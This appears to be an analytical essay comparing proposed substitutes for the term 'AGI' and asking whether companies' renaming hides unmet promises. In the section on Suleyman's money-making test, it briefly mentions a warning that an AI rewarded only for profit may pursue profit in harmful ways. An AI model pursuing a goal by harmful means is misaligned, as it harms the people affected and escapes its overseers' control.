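Goldfeder and colleagues consider SAI feasible because the system only has to be able to learn each task, not do all of them at once. That helps with the energy budget but does not avoid the No Free Lunch problem, which also applies to methods of learning. No learner can adapt to everything faster than every other learner. SAI avoids this problem only because it is limited to important tasks, so the definition depends heavily on what counts as important.

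Goldfeder and colleagues restrict SAI to tasks with "utility", which excludes an infinite number of useless ones, but they do not define utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards and leave the choice to others as "largely orthogonal" to their argument. But the choice changes what SAI is. If the standard is economic value, SAI is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, except that the system has to learn the tasks rather than do them, and unpaid work such as raising a child is excluded. If the standard is societal agreement, someone has to find out what society considers useful, and a patients' group and a defence ministry would list different tasks. If the company building the system draws up the list, it can choose tasks its system already learns well.

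The paper also words its definition in two ways. The abstract requires SAI to exceed humans at anything important they can do. The formal definition requires it to be able to exceed them at "any task humans can do" and to learn useful tasks beyond the human range. A system that could learn every paid job but never learn to tell a good joke might count as SAI under the first wording but would not under the second.

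SAI is measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but it doesn't specify a unit for speed. Suppose one system learns a card game from 20 games spread over a day, and another learns it by playing ten million games against itself in an hour. The second takes less time but needs 500,000 times as much practice. The result also depends on what each system knew beforehand, since one that has seen a similar game may need no practice. SAI's metric, as stated, doesn't account for prior knowledge or practice, while Chollet's definition accounts for both.

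ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a working test. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of its levels. By this measure, an existing system already adapts faster than people in one kind of game. To show that it was SAI, testers would have to run a similar test with important tasks, such as learning a new surgical procedure, and would again need an agreed list of such tasks.

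Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, but nobody can tell whether a system exceeds humans without measuring humans too. Their definition is, as they say, "most similar" to Chollet's. It adds tasks beyond the human range and drops the word "general", but leaves out the controls that make his definition usable in an experiment.

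### The research that SAI favours

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a field aiming at fast adaptation should invest in self-supervised learning and world models. In self-supervised learning, a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it from the rest. World models predict how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions, so that the system can plan. The researchers favour models that predict a compact summary of a scene instead of every pixel. LeCun has worked on this approach for years under the name Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture.

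They contrast it with the models behind today's chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They say the errors of such models grow exponentially with length, and cite a lecture in which LeCun gave the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one. Models that check their own work break the second assumption. If the formula described them well, Astra's mathematics score would be close to impossible.

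The link between SAI and world models is looser than Goldfeder and colleagues imply. They acknowledge that developers also train chatbots with self-supervised learning, and they say that SAI does not require a particular design. A researcher could therefore accept SAI as a goal and pursue it with language models.

LeCun has a commercial interest in the matter. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs (Brown University, 2026), which builds world models. In March 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the company announced $1.03 billion in initial funding (AI Agent Knowledge Base, *Yann LeCun AMI Labs*). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, also opposes using the term AGI and says the company does not chase labels. yam News' *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), which reports his remarks, suggests that this stance may also be a strategy to present AMI Labs as the "science first" alternative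 to its rivals.

The company's name is a label of this kind. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records a talk in Paris in February 2025 in which LeCun, who still worked at Meta, said that his group disliked "AGI" because human intelligence is specialised. He called the group's goal Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI, so SAI was at least the second replacement he had backed in about a year. He objected to "AGI" before AMI Labs existed, so his argument cannot have originated with the company. His preference for world models is just as old, though, and a goal defined by adaptation suits that research better than one defined by finished work.

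### Other single names

A similar-sounding term, Artificial Adaptive Intelligence (AAI), appeared in May 2026 in Boris Kriuk's book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*. Kriuk is concerned with how much machine learning depends on hyperparameters, the settings people choose before and during training, such as the number of layers in a network or how large a correction it makes after each error. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves more than fifty such decisions and sometimes several hundred. The fewer settings a system needs from people while still performing competitively on a diverse range of tasks, the closer it is to AAI, though every current system still needs some.

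Kriuk keeps the term "AGI" but proposes AAI as an earlier stage, made up of adaptive systems. In this scheme, narrow systems have many settings, and automated systems tune those settings using software that has settings of its own. Adaptive systems have no settings, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk thinks making models larger will not be enough. Larger models cover more tasks, but a large language model stays a language model even when a simple decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better.

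A system could do well on AAI and badly on SAI, or the reverse, even though both sound like measures of adaptability. It could learn new skills quickly because engineers had carefully set hundreds of hyperparameters, or it could need no settings and learn slowly. People can count settings, which is an advantage of Kriuk's definition, but they have to agree on what a setting is. Kriuk includes the choice of a prompt, the instruction a user types, and by that standard even a very capable assistant may never reach zero settings. The requirement of "a diverse distribution of tasks" is as vague as "general". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) had also already used "AAI" for its own levels, the highest of which is "Full AGI".

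Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial Capable Intelligence" in 2023 for AI that can carry out complex, multi-step tasks in the real world. His test is whether an AI given $100,000 can turn it into $1 million within several months. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approve of testing AI on a long task that people value, but warn that an AI rewarded only for profit may pursue it in harmful ways. The test is narrow, but of the people proposing these names, only Suleyman says plainly what would count as success.

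Some new names are not meant to replace the term AGI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) use the title term for large societies of AI agents and people, and suggest that AGI may arrive in this form instead of as a single mind.

### Milestones in place of a name

Toner, who thinks "AGI" has become too vague, separates two things people use it to predict. Some mean that AI still has a long way to go, and she suggests that they simply say so. Others expect the world to change sharply at some point. She advises them to name the event that would cause the change and explain why it would. Her list has four examples:

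- AI that fully automates AI research, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion", with each generation of systems building a better one.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and irreversible job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply energy or chips and could therefore do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

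Unlike SAI's definition, these milestones include a reason to care about them. They can also happen in any order and many years apart. A government worried about unemployment could watch for the second and ignore the fourth.

Some of these milestones are harder to check than others. A laboratory can tell whether people still contribute to its research, but outsiders would need access to its records, and people could disagree about whether research is "fully" automated if someone still signs off on experiments. The second milestone has the same measurement problem as SAI. Self-sufficiency is hard to demonstrate without removing the people, so observers would have to infer it from factories and power stations that already run without them. Consciousness is the hardest to check because, as Morris and colleagues point out, scientists have no agreed way to detect it.

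A list of milestones is also less convenient than a single term. A newspaper can ask a hundred researchers when they expect AGI and print one number, while four milestones need four questions and four numbers. But the single number was never very informative, because people understand "AGI" so differently.

### Keeping "AGI" but grading it

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed keeping the term AGI and dividing it into levels. They reviewed nine definitions and settled on six principles for a good one. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. It should cover both breadth and performance, and should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. It should not require that the system be deployed. It should use tasks that people value in real life, and describe a series of stages instead of one endpoint.

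"Levels of AGI" proposes rating AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill. In a test of English writing, for example, the comparison group includes only fluent English speakers. To reach a given level, a system must perform at that level or higher on most cognitive tasks.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
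| Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
| Artificial superintelligence | Better than all humans |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI on their scale of AGI levels. They also placed other people's definitions on the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits the Emerging level, Legg's definition fits Competent AGI, and OpenAI's fits Exceptional AGI. People who seem to disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what the systems can do but use "AGI" to mean different levels. The scale also separates ability from autonomy, since the owner of a very capable system may still choose to use it only as a tool.

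Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks to include, whether any should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but below 100%. "Most cognitive tasks" therefore leaves the tasks unspecified, as "important" does in the definition of SAI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the scale has five grades of performance but only two of breadth, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five levels of breadth for AI agents.

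DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, fills part of the gap. It compares systems with people across ten mental faculties, giving both the same tools and conditions. The tasks are new to the developers and have been checked by an independent party. Some faculties still lack good tests, particularly learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The paper also changes the comparison group from adults with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, whose median will be lower for any specialised skill. A system could therefore pass the 2026 median and still fall short of the 2023 standard for Competent AGI, so a company that announces either result should say which group it used.

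Shane Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, uses a simpler scale when he speaks in public. On a podcast in December 2025, he defined "Minimal AGI" as an AI that can handle at least the ordinary mental tasks most people manage, according to StationLM's *Google DeepMind*. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had defined "AGI" in nearly the same words he now uses for Minimal AGI. He changed the label but kept the concept, so his earlier forecasts remain comparable with his later ones.

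Legg has also described a test for Minimal AGI. The system must first pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and the system qualifies if they find none. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance of Minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years later.

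The grades show a disagreement that the term "AGI" alone hides. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. His date is close to Legg's, but his standard is higher. He proposes an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Legg reserves achievements of that kind for full AGI, which he expected to take some years longer.

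### Restating "AGI by 2028"

Suppose a forecaster writes "AGI by 2028" and somebody offers a bet on it. They would first have to agree on whether "by 2028" means before the year begins or before it ends, and then on what counts as AGI. If the deadline is the end of 2028, the forecast might read as follows under each approach. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Approach | The forecast restated | What people could check | What they would still have to agree on |
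|---|---|---|---|
| SAI | One system learns each of 200 important tasks to above professional level, with no more practice than a person needs | Its skill after each hour or attempt, compared with people learning the same task | Who picks the 200 tasks, and how to count practice and prior knowledge |
| Artificial Adaptive Intelligence | One system matches expert-tuned systems on 50 varied problems with no human choosing any settings | The number of settings, and the scores | Whether prompts and built-in defaults count as settings |
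| Toner's milestones | A leading laboratory produces its next top model with no human contribution to the research | Records of who proposed, wrote and ran each part | Who gets to see the records, and whether final approval counts as a contribution |
| Levels of AGI | One system reaches the median of skilled adults on at least 90% of a published list of cognitive tasks | Percentile scores on each task | The list, and the 90% |
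| Minimal AGI | One system passes a set of typical cognitive tasks, and testers then find no weak point in six months | The scores, and any failure the testers find | How common a task must be for failure at it to count |

The version for Minimal AGI requires a six-month search that ends by the deadline, so the system has to exist by the end of June 2028. A forecaster who expects such a system to appear in autumn 2028 should therefore bet against this version.

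All five versions are much easier to settle than the original because they add detail. The forecaster could keep the term AGI and define it in any of these ways without losing anything. "SAI by 2028", without the 200 tasks, would be about as hard to settle as "AGI by 2028". The version based on Artificial Adaptive Intelligence is fairly easy to check, but it is a poor substitute for the original because a system could meet it without approaching human ability at most things. The milestone is the best choice if the forecaster is worried about AI improving itself. The Levels and Minimal AGI come closer to what most people mean by AGI.

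The choice matters because the milestone forecast could prove right and the forecast of Minimal AGI wrong. By the end of 2028, for example, a laboratory's AI agents might do all of its research and still misread simple diagrams that any adult could follow.

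## What names do companies and governments use instead?

Goldfeder and colleagues defined their new name. Company leaders mostly first told interviewers that they disliked the term "AGI". Several of their companies later adopted their own names, only some of which have a definition. In September 2026 the US government adopted one of these names, "superintelligence", to mean something different.

### Who turned away from "AGI", and why

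Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the term earlier than most. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses "powerful AI" instead, and he adds in brackets, "I dislike the term AGI". A footnote calls the term imprecise and says it "has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He criticizes both in the introduction, where he says he is put off by company leaders who talk about the post-AGI world like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes other people take the subject less seriously.

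In an interview that Schacht quotes on his blog, Amodei gave another reason. He sees AI improving along a smooth curve. If "AGI" means that AI will do more and more of what people do until it surpasses them, he believes in it, but if it is "some discrete thing", it is "just a meaningless buzzword". Schacht notes that Amodei's essay comes close to describing a discrete point. The two views are compatible, because something that improves smoothly can still cross a threshold at a particular time. But this is equally true of AGI, so smooth progress is not much of a reason to prefer one name for a threshold over another.

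Sam Altman of OpenAI told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had become a "very sloppy term". OpenAI divides progress into five levels, and Altman said each level had people who would call it AGI. He still used the term himself, writing in *Reflections*, a blog post from the same month, that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because companies and individuals define it in different ways. CNBC wrote in its headline, which Lockwood cites in his online notes on AGI, that Altman was "not alone".

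Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would look for 10% growth in the world economy instead. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said on another podcast that August that he tends to steer away from conversations about AGI because people's definitions differ so much that the difficulty of the problem varies enormously between them. In January 2026 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told CNBC that the idea might be outdated. She said AI had already passed the human level by some definitions, for example in writing code, yet still could not do many things that people can.

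A new name would not answer most of these complaints. Altman and Dean object that people mean different things by "AGI", which a written definition would fix. Nadella objects to companies awarding themselves the title, and they could do that with any title. Daniela Amodei argues, much as Toner does, that AI has become too uneven for a single comparison with humans, and that objection applies equally to every name for a single threshold. Only Dario Amodei, who dislikes the term's science-fiction associations, objects mainly to the word.

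Many people in the industry still use the term AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind still give dates for it, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, used the word in September 2026 when he thought the company had achieved it. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AI lab in San Francisco, left in February 2026, explaining that "with AGI so close" he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities (Bonifield, 2026, *Amazon’s AGI lab leader is leaving*).

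The evidence for a shift consists of quotations like these. By December 2025 there were enough of them for the journalist Hayden Field to report on the renaming in The Verge. Several leaders criticised the term within about fifteen months, but that does not show that their companies use it less. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often companies use "AGI" and its rivals in earnings calls or official documents.

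### Powerful AI

Of the companies' replacement terms, Amodei's has by far the most detailed definition. He lists six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
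- It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or cooperate, as people do.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

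The first four properties describe a very high level of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching one well-educated adult, while Amodei requires a system to be better than the best people at anything a person can do remotely. Such a system would be at or near superintelligence, the top level on DeepMind's scale of AGI, so Amodei did not lower the standard when he changed the name.

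Like OpenAI's charter, his list covers doing work but not learning to do it. A system could have all six properties and still need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar game, so it might fail Chollet's standard. The list also omits long-term memory, although a system would probably need some substitute for it to work for weeks like "a smart employee."

The last two properties depend partly on hardware. One million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in an hour as ten million people. Somebody who stole the model and ran it on a few machines would have one or two geniuses rather than a country of them. These properties suit the purpose of Amodei's essay, which is about how much science and medicine could speed up in the five to ten years after such AI arrives. That depends on the number and speed of the virtual researchers as well as on how clever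 each one is.

Outsiders could check some of Amodei's criteria for powerful AI, since a proof is either right or wrong and they can measure speed. Other criteria are harder to check, because readers will disagree about which novels are extremely good, and his list of relevant fields ends with "etc." He also does not say what to conclude if a system has five of the six properties, or is better than Nobel Prize winners at mathematics but mediocre at fiction. Such a mixed result is likely because AI's abilities are uneven.

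Amodei repeats his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", though it might take much longer. In the later essay, as Fortune (2026) reports, he thought it might come as soon as the next one to two years, by early 2027 or early 2028. Both forecasts are about how soon it could come, not the most likely date. Because he kept the same definition, readers can compare them and see that the early end of his range has moved slightly later.

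### Personal, humanist and useful

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 30 July 2025, does not mention AGI. Zuckerberg writes that Meta has begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence is "now in sight". He does not define superintelligence, but says it would help its owner achieve their goals, create things, have adventures and be a better friend. He expects people to use it mainly through devices such as glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears.

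Zuckerberg contrasts this with others in the industry who want to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". The first phrase is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, so he is fairly openly proposing a different goal as well as a different word.

Meta could meet much of this description without building anything superintelligent. Glasses that remind the wearer of a friend's birthday and suggest a present would help them, in a small way, be a better friend. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also uses the word in its older sense, which presumably does not describe what Meta plans to put in its glasses. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes his recent warning that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of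 superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

Microsoft's version came three months after Zuckerberg's letter. On 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's consumer AI unit, announced a new team to build "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited his work until then, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines the term as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". Suleyman wants systems that focus on particular problems and have limited autonomy, and he rejects the idea of a race to AGI.

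Suleyman's main example is medicine. The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes difficult cases for its readers to diagnose. He reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85% of them, while human doctors solved about 20% at most and needed to order many more expensive tests. He expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years. By this he means expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in clinics.

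People could test this target, but calling it superintelligence stretches the word. Earlier in the same essay, Suleyman describes AGI as AI that can match humans at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond that. A system that excels only at diagnosis is narrow AI by the usual definition, even if it is very useful. If it counts as a medical superintelligence, then Deep Blue was a chess superintelligence in 1997. Suleyman thinks specialised systems are easier to control, which is a serious reason to prefer them. He could have made the same case without the word "superintelligence", though it would probably have attracted less attention.

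The other half of Suleyman's definition is that the AI "always" works for people. Nobody could confirm this by testing, because it is a promise about every future situation. He writes that nobody he has met, including developers, safety researchers and policy experts, has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than us. Humanist superintelligence has no equivalent of the money-making test he proposed for "Artificial Capable Intelligence".

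Amazon's phrase, "useful general intelligence", is the closest of the four to the original. The company also kept using "AGI". Amazon Science's *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco* announced the "Amazon AGI SF Lab", which would begin by working on "useful AI agents", meaning software that acts for people as well as answering them. Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at the lab, later gave a talk titled *Useful General Intelligence* about making such agents reliable. Amazon Science's description of a podcast she hosts also uses the phrase and mentions the scientific breakthroughs still required to achieve it. Amazon does not appear to have defined the phrase.

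"Useful" is an odd word for a distant goal, because tools as simple as a pocket calculator are already useful. The lab's product gives a better idea of what Amazon wanted. *Agents, codebases, and teams* (Khandelwal, 2026) describes Nova Act, a service for building agents that use a web browser to test software, fill in forms, extract data and make bookings. Amazon could set a clear target for this, such as completing 99 out of 100 bookings correctly, but a system could meet that target and still be bad at nearly everything else. According to Khandelwal, Amazon closed the San Francisco team in July 2026, during wider layoffs in its AGI division, but still sells Nova Act.

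| Name | What it mainly names | What outsiders could check | What they would struggle to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | A level of ability, with the hardware to run millions of copies | Proofs, speed, length of unsupervised work | Whether it beats Nobel Prize winners in "most relevant fields" |
| Personal superintelligence | A purpose and a product | How many people use it, and for what | Whether it is superintelligent, since Meta sets no level |
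| Humanist superintelligence | A purpose, with limits on what the AI may do | Results in one field, such as diagnosis | Whether it will always serve people |
| Useful general intelligence | A kind of product | How often agents finish their tasks | How many kinds of task make it "general" |

Amodei's term is the only one of the four that could replace AGI in a forecast. "Powerful AI by 2028" would still need a more precise definition before anyone could bet on it, but the two sides could argue about whether a system has the properties he lists. A forecast of "personal superintelligence by 2028" might come true merely because Meta gave an app that name.

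### How "superintelligence" came closer

The early AGI researchers used "superintelligence" for what would come after AGI. OpenAI still treated it as fairly distant in May 2023, when, according to Lockwood, the company said superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. By January 2025, OpenAI was working toward it. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

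Meta and Microsoft then put "superintelligence" into the names of their own projects. Suleyman remarked in November 2025 that the whole field seemed to be talking about superintelligence that year. The word is also now used for something people can own or count. Zuckerberg writes about everyone having "a personal superintelligence", and Suleyman about a series of "domain specific superintelligences". People used to talk about superintelligence as a point that the world might reach once, but these phrases make it sound more like a product.

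Naming a project after its goal is not dishonest. People don't assume that a cancer research institute has cured cancer, and neither Zuckerberg nor Suleyman claimed in 2025 that his company had already built a superintelligence. But the name could confuse customers later, if a superintelligence team releases an assistant and it is unclear whether "superintelligence" describes the assistant or the team's goal.

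Using "superintelligence" for a system limited to one field also lets a company avoid saying whether it has achieved AGI. If superintelligence means going far beyond humans at all tasks, a company that announces it also implies that it has reached AGI, because a system has to match humans at all tasks before it can far exceed them. But Microsoft could build a superintelligence for medicine, and then others for energy and education, without ever building a system with the general ability that people expected from AGI.

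Toner's case for using "superintelligence" depended on such AI still being far away. Companies that use the term for products they expect within a few years weaken that case.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, President Donald Trump changed the name of AI as a whole, not AGI. He objected to "artificial", a word that critics of AGI have mostly left alone. He told the UN General Assembly that it "makes intelligence fake", as Schwartz (2026) reports in *'Artificial' or 'super'?*. The word can also just mean that people made something, as with artificial light, which is real light. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out at the time that the president's new name was "an existing term of art".

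Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September, he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows.

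Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not alter any statute or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order defines "Super Intelligence" using the U.S. Code's existing definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

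A spam filter and Deep Blue both fit this definition. The official justification, in the passage of the order that Giella quotes, is that "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced ones, do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. That might be a reason to rename those systems, but the order also renames simpler ones, such as spam filters.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to put into law, and to consider whether "SI" should replace "AI" in existing statutes. The deadline was 28 November, and the White House does not seem to have published a proposal.

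Sources disagree about what the leaders of six technology companies, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Brockman, signed. Stanciuc says their signatures appear on the order itself, below Trump's. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that they signed a separate accord, which is more plausible because an executive order needs only the president's signature. Either way, the signatures are weak evidence that the companies have changed what they mean by superintelligence.

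Agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms in use in early December. A State Department page on supply chains describes the project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their titles, though those titles may well predate the order. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

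None of this is evidence about why companies moved away from "AGI", because the government was not renaming an unkept promise. But it does make "superintelligence" a worse replacement. If a department says it uses Super Intelligence, readers cannot tell whether it has a machine that outthinks every human or ordinary software, such as a program that sorts post.

The ambiguity could matter in law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for advanced language models that have reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly the older meaning. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, presumably also has the older meaning in mind, but a ban that used the definition in Trump's order would apply to spam filters.

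## Why do sceptics suspect that a new name hides a failure?

Several of the company leaders who turned against the term "AGI" had recently promised to build it. Sceptics doubt that this is a coincidence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies raised money by promising AGI.
2. AGI did not arrive.
3. The companies then called the term useless and adopted names that are harder to test.
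4. So the change of name conceals the failure.

Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* (January 2026) says the industry is "suddenly, collectively backing off the promise" of AGI after earmarking trillions of dollars for data centres. Some people in the industry say this is because they now have loftier goals. Gizmodo prefers "a simpler explanation", that large language models, the technology that got most of the money, cannot reach AGI. The article cites a paper from Apple, a study that calls the step-by-step reasoning of language models "a mirage", and a remark by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, that "pure scaling will not get us to AGI".

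"Suddenly" and "collectively" are too strong, because the article's list of leaders includes Dario Amodei, who says he has "always disliked" the term and said so in writing in October 2024. The article's evidence about what the technology can do is also not enough to show concealment, which depends on what company leaders believed. A leader who wrongly thinks that language models will reach AGI would not be changing the name to hide a failure.

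The article does capture a real change of mood. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) traces this change to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's head of sales had called her team "AGI Sherpas", and Sam Altman had written in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Many people therefore expected a breakthrough, but got what Goldman describes as incremental improvements. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, said GPT-5 was impressive but nowhere near AGI, because it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and grounded experience. Altman also dismissed the term as not very useful in August. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, now urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

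The timing is weaker evidence against Altman than it seems, because he had already complained about the term in January 2025, before GPT-5 was released. GPT-5's reception may have made him keener to repeat the complaint, but it cannot have given him the idea.

Hardly anyone disputes the sceptics' premise that talk of AGI helped companies raise money. Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, and OpenAI's president thinks it more or less has. Sceptics also claim that the new names are harder to test. This is true of Meta's "personal superintelligence" but mostly false of Amodei's "powerful AI", which has a more detailed definition than most people ever gave AGI.

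### Moving the standard and keeping the name

Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, an essay that seems to date from early 2025, argues that companies were evading the standard well before they changed the name. He thinks that the meaning of AGI has long been "reasonably clear". In May 2023 he defined it as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Goertzel and Shane Legg both accepted this wording. Around the same time, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis offered Elon Musk a bet on some concrete tests. An AI would have to follow a film or a novel well enough to explain the characters' motives, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translate mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. (AI has since come much further in mathematics than robots have in kitchens.)

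Marcus describes four ways in which people avoid such tests:

- They define AGI by economically valuable work. He objects that a company could automate every job one at a time, with a separate narrow system for each, and never build anything general.
- They define it by profit. If $100 billion in profits is enough, he says, then the iPhone achieved AGI long ago.
- They declare victory, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig did in 2023, by fitting the definition to whatever current systems can do.
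- They give no definition, and write whole essays about the consequences of AGI without committing themselves to what it is.

He presents the economic definition as "mission creep" from a phrase that OpenAI used in February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but the economic definition was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company had both definitions and could use whichever suited the occasion. That is a fair complaint, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lowered the standard after falling short. "Reasonably clear" is also generous, because there is no agreed measure of human resourcefulness, and the tests in the bet are much clearer than the definition.

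Still, the list is useful because it shows that changing the name is only one way to escape a target. A company can also keep the name and announce success, which anyone watching only for new names will miss. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to doing this in September 2026. Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence combines two methods by dropping the old word and leaving the new one undefined.

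### What would support each version?

The strong version of the suspicion is that companies are renaming AGI because AI progress has stalled. Gizmodo comes close to saying this, though a technology can have a limit it hasn't yet reached. Good evidence of a stall would be several generations of models that use more computing power but do no better than their predecessors on tests their developers have not seen. To connect the stall with the renaming, a sceptic would also need signs that company leaders knew about it, such as internal documents from before they changed their language. The case would be stronger if the companies with the most disappointing models had changed their language first.

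Sceptics mostly offer expert opinion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That was a striking result given how much the industry was spending on scale. But the forecast is more than a year and a half old and concerns only whether scaling will eventually produce AGI. Someone who agrees with the 76% could still expect scaling to bring years of rapid improvement.

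The weak version of the suspicion is that AI is improving but the renaming hides missing abilities. Sceptics would need different evidence for this, showing that a company promised a specific ability under the name AGI, that the ability is still missing, and that the company's new definition leaves it out. Continuous learning, which Goertzel found lacking in GPT-5, is an obvious candidate, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI leaves it out. But Amodei avoided the term AGI, so he can hardly have broken a promise made under it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind promised something as broad as human cognition, and he still calls it AGI.

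Meta fits the weak version best. Goldman quotes Zuckerberg's commitment to "building full general intelligence", but in July 2025 Zuckerberg offered personal superintelligence instead, without saying how capable it would be. Even here the evidence is incomplete. Zuckerberg had said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, so nobody can list exactly which abilities he dropped.

Rapid progress would refute the strong version, but it would refute the weak version only if it came in the missing abilities. The weak version can also be true without anyone intending to deceive, because a new name can make an old promise hard to trace.

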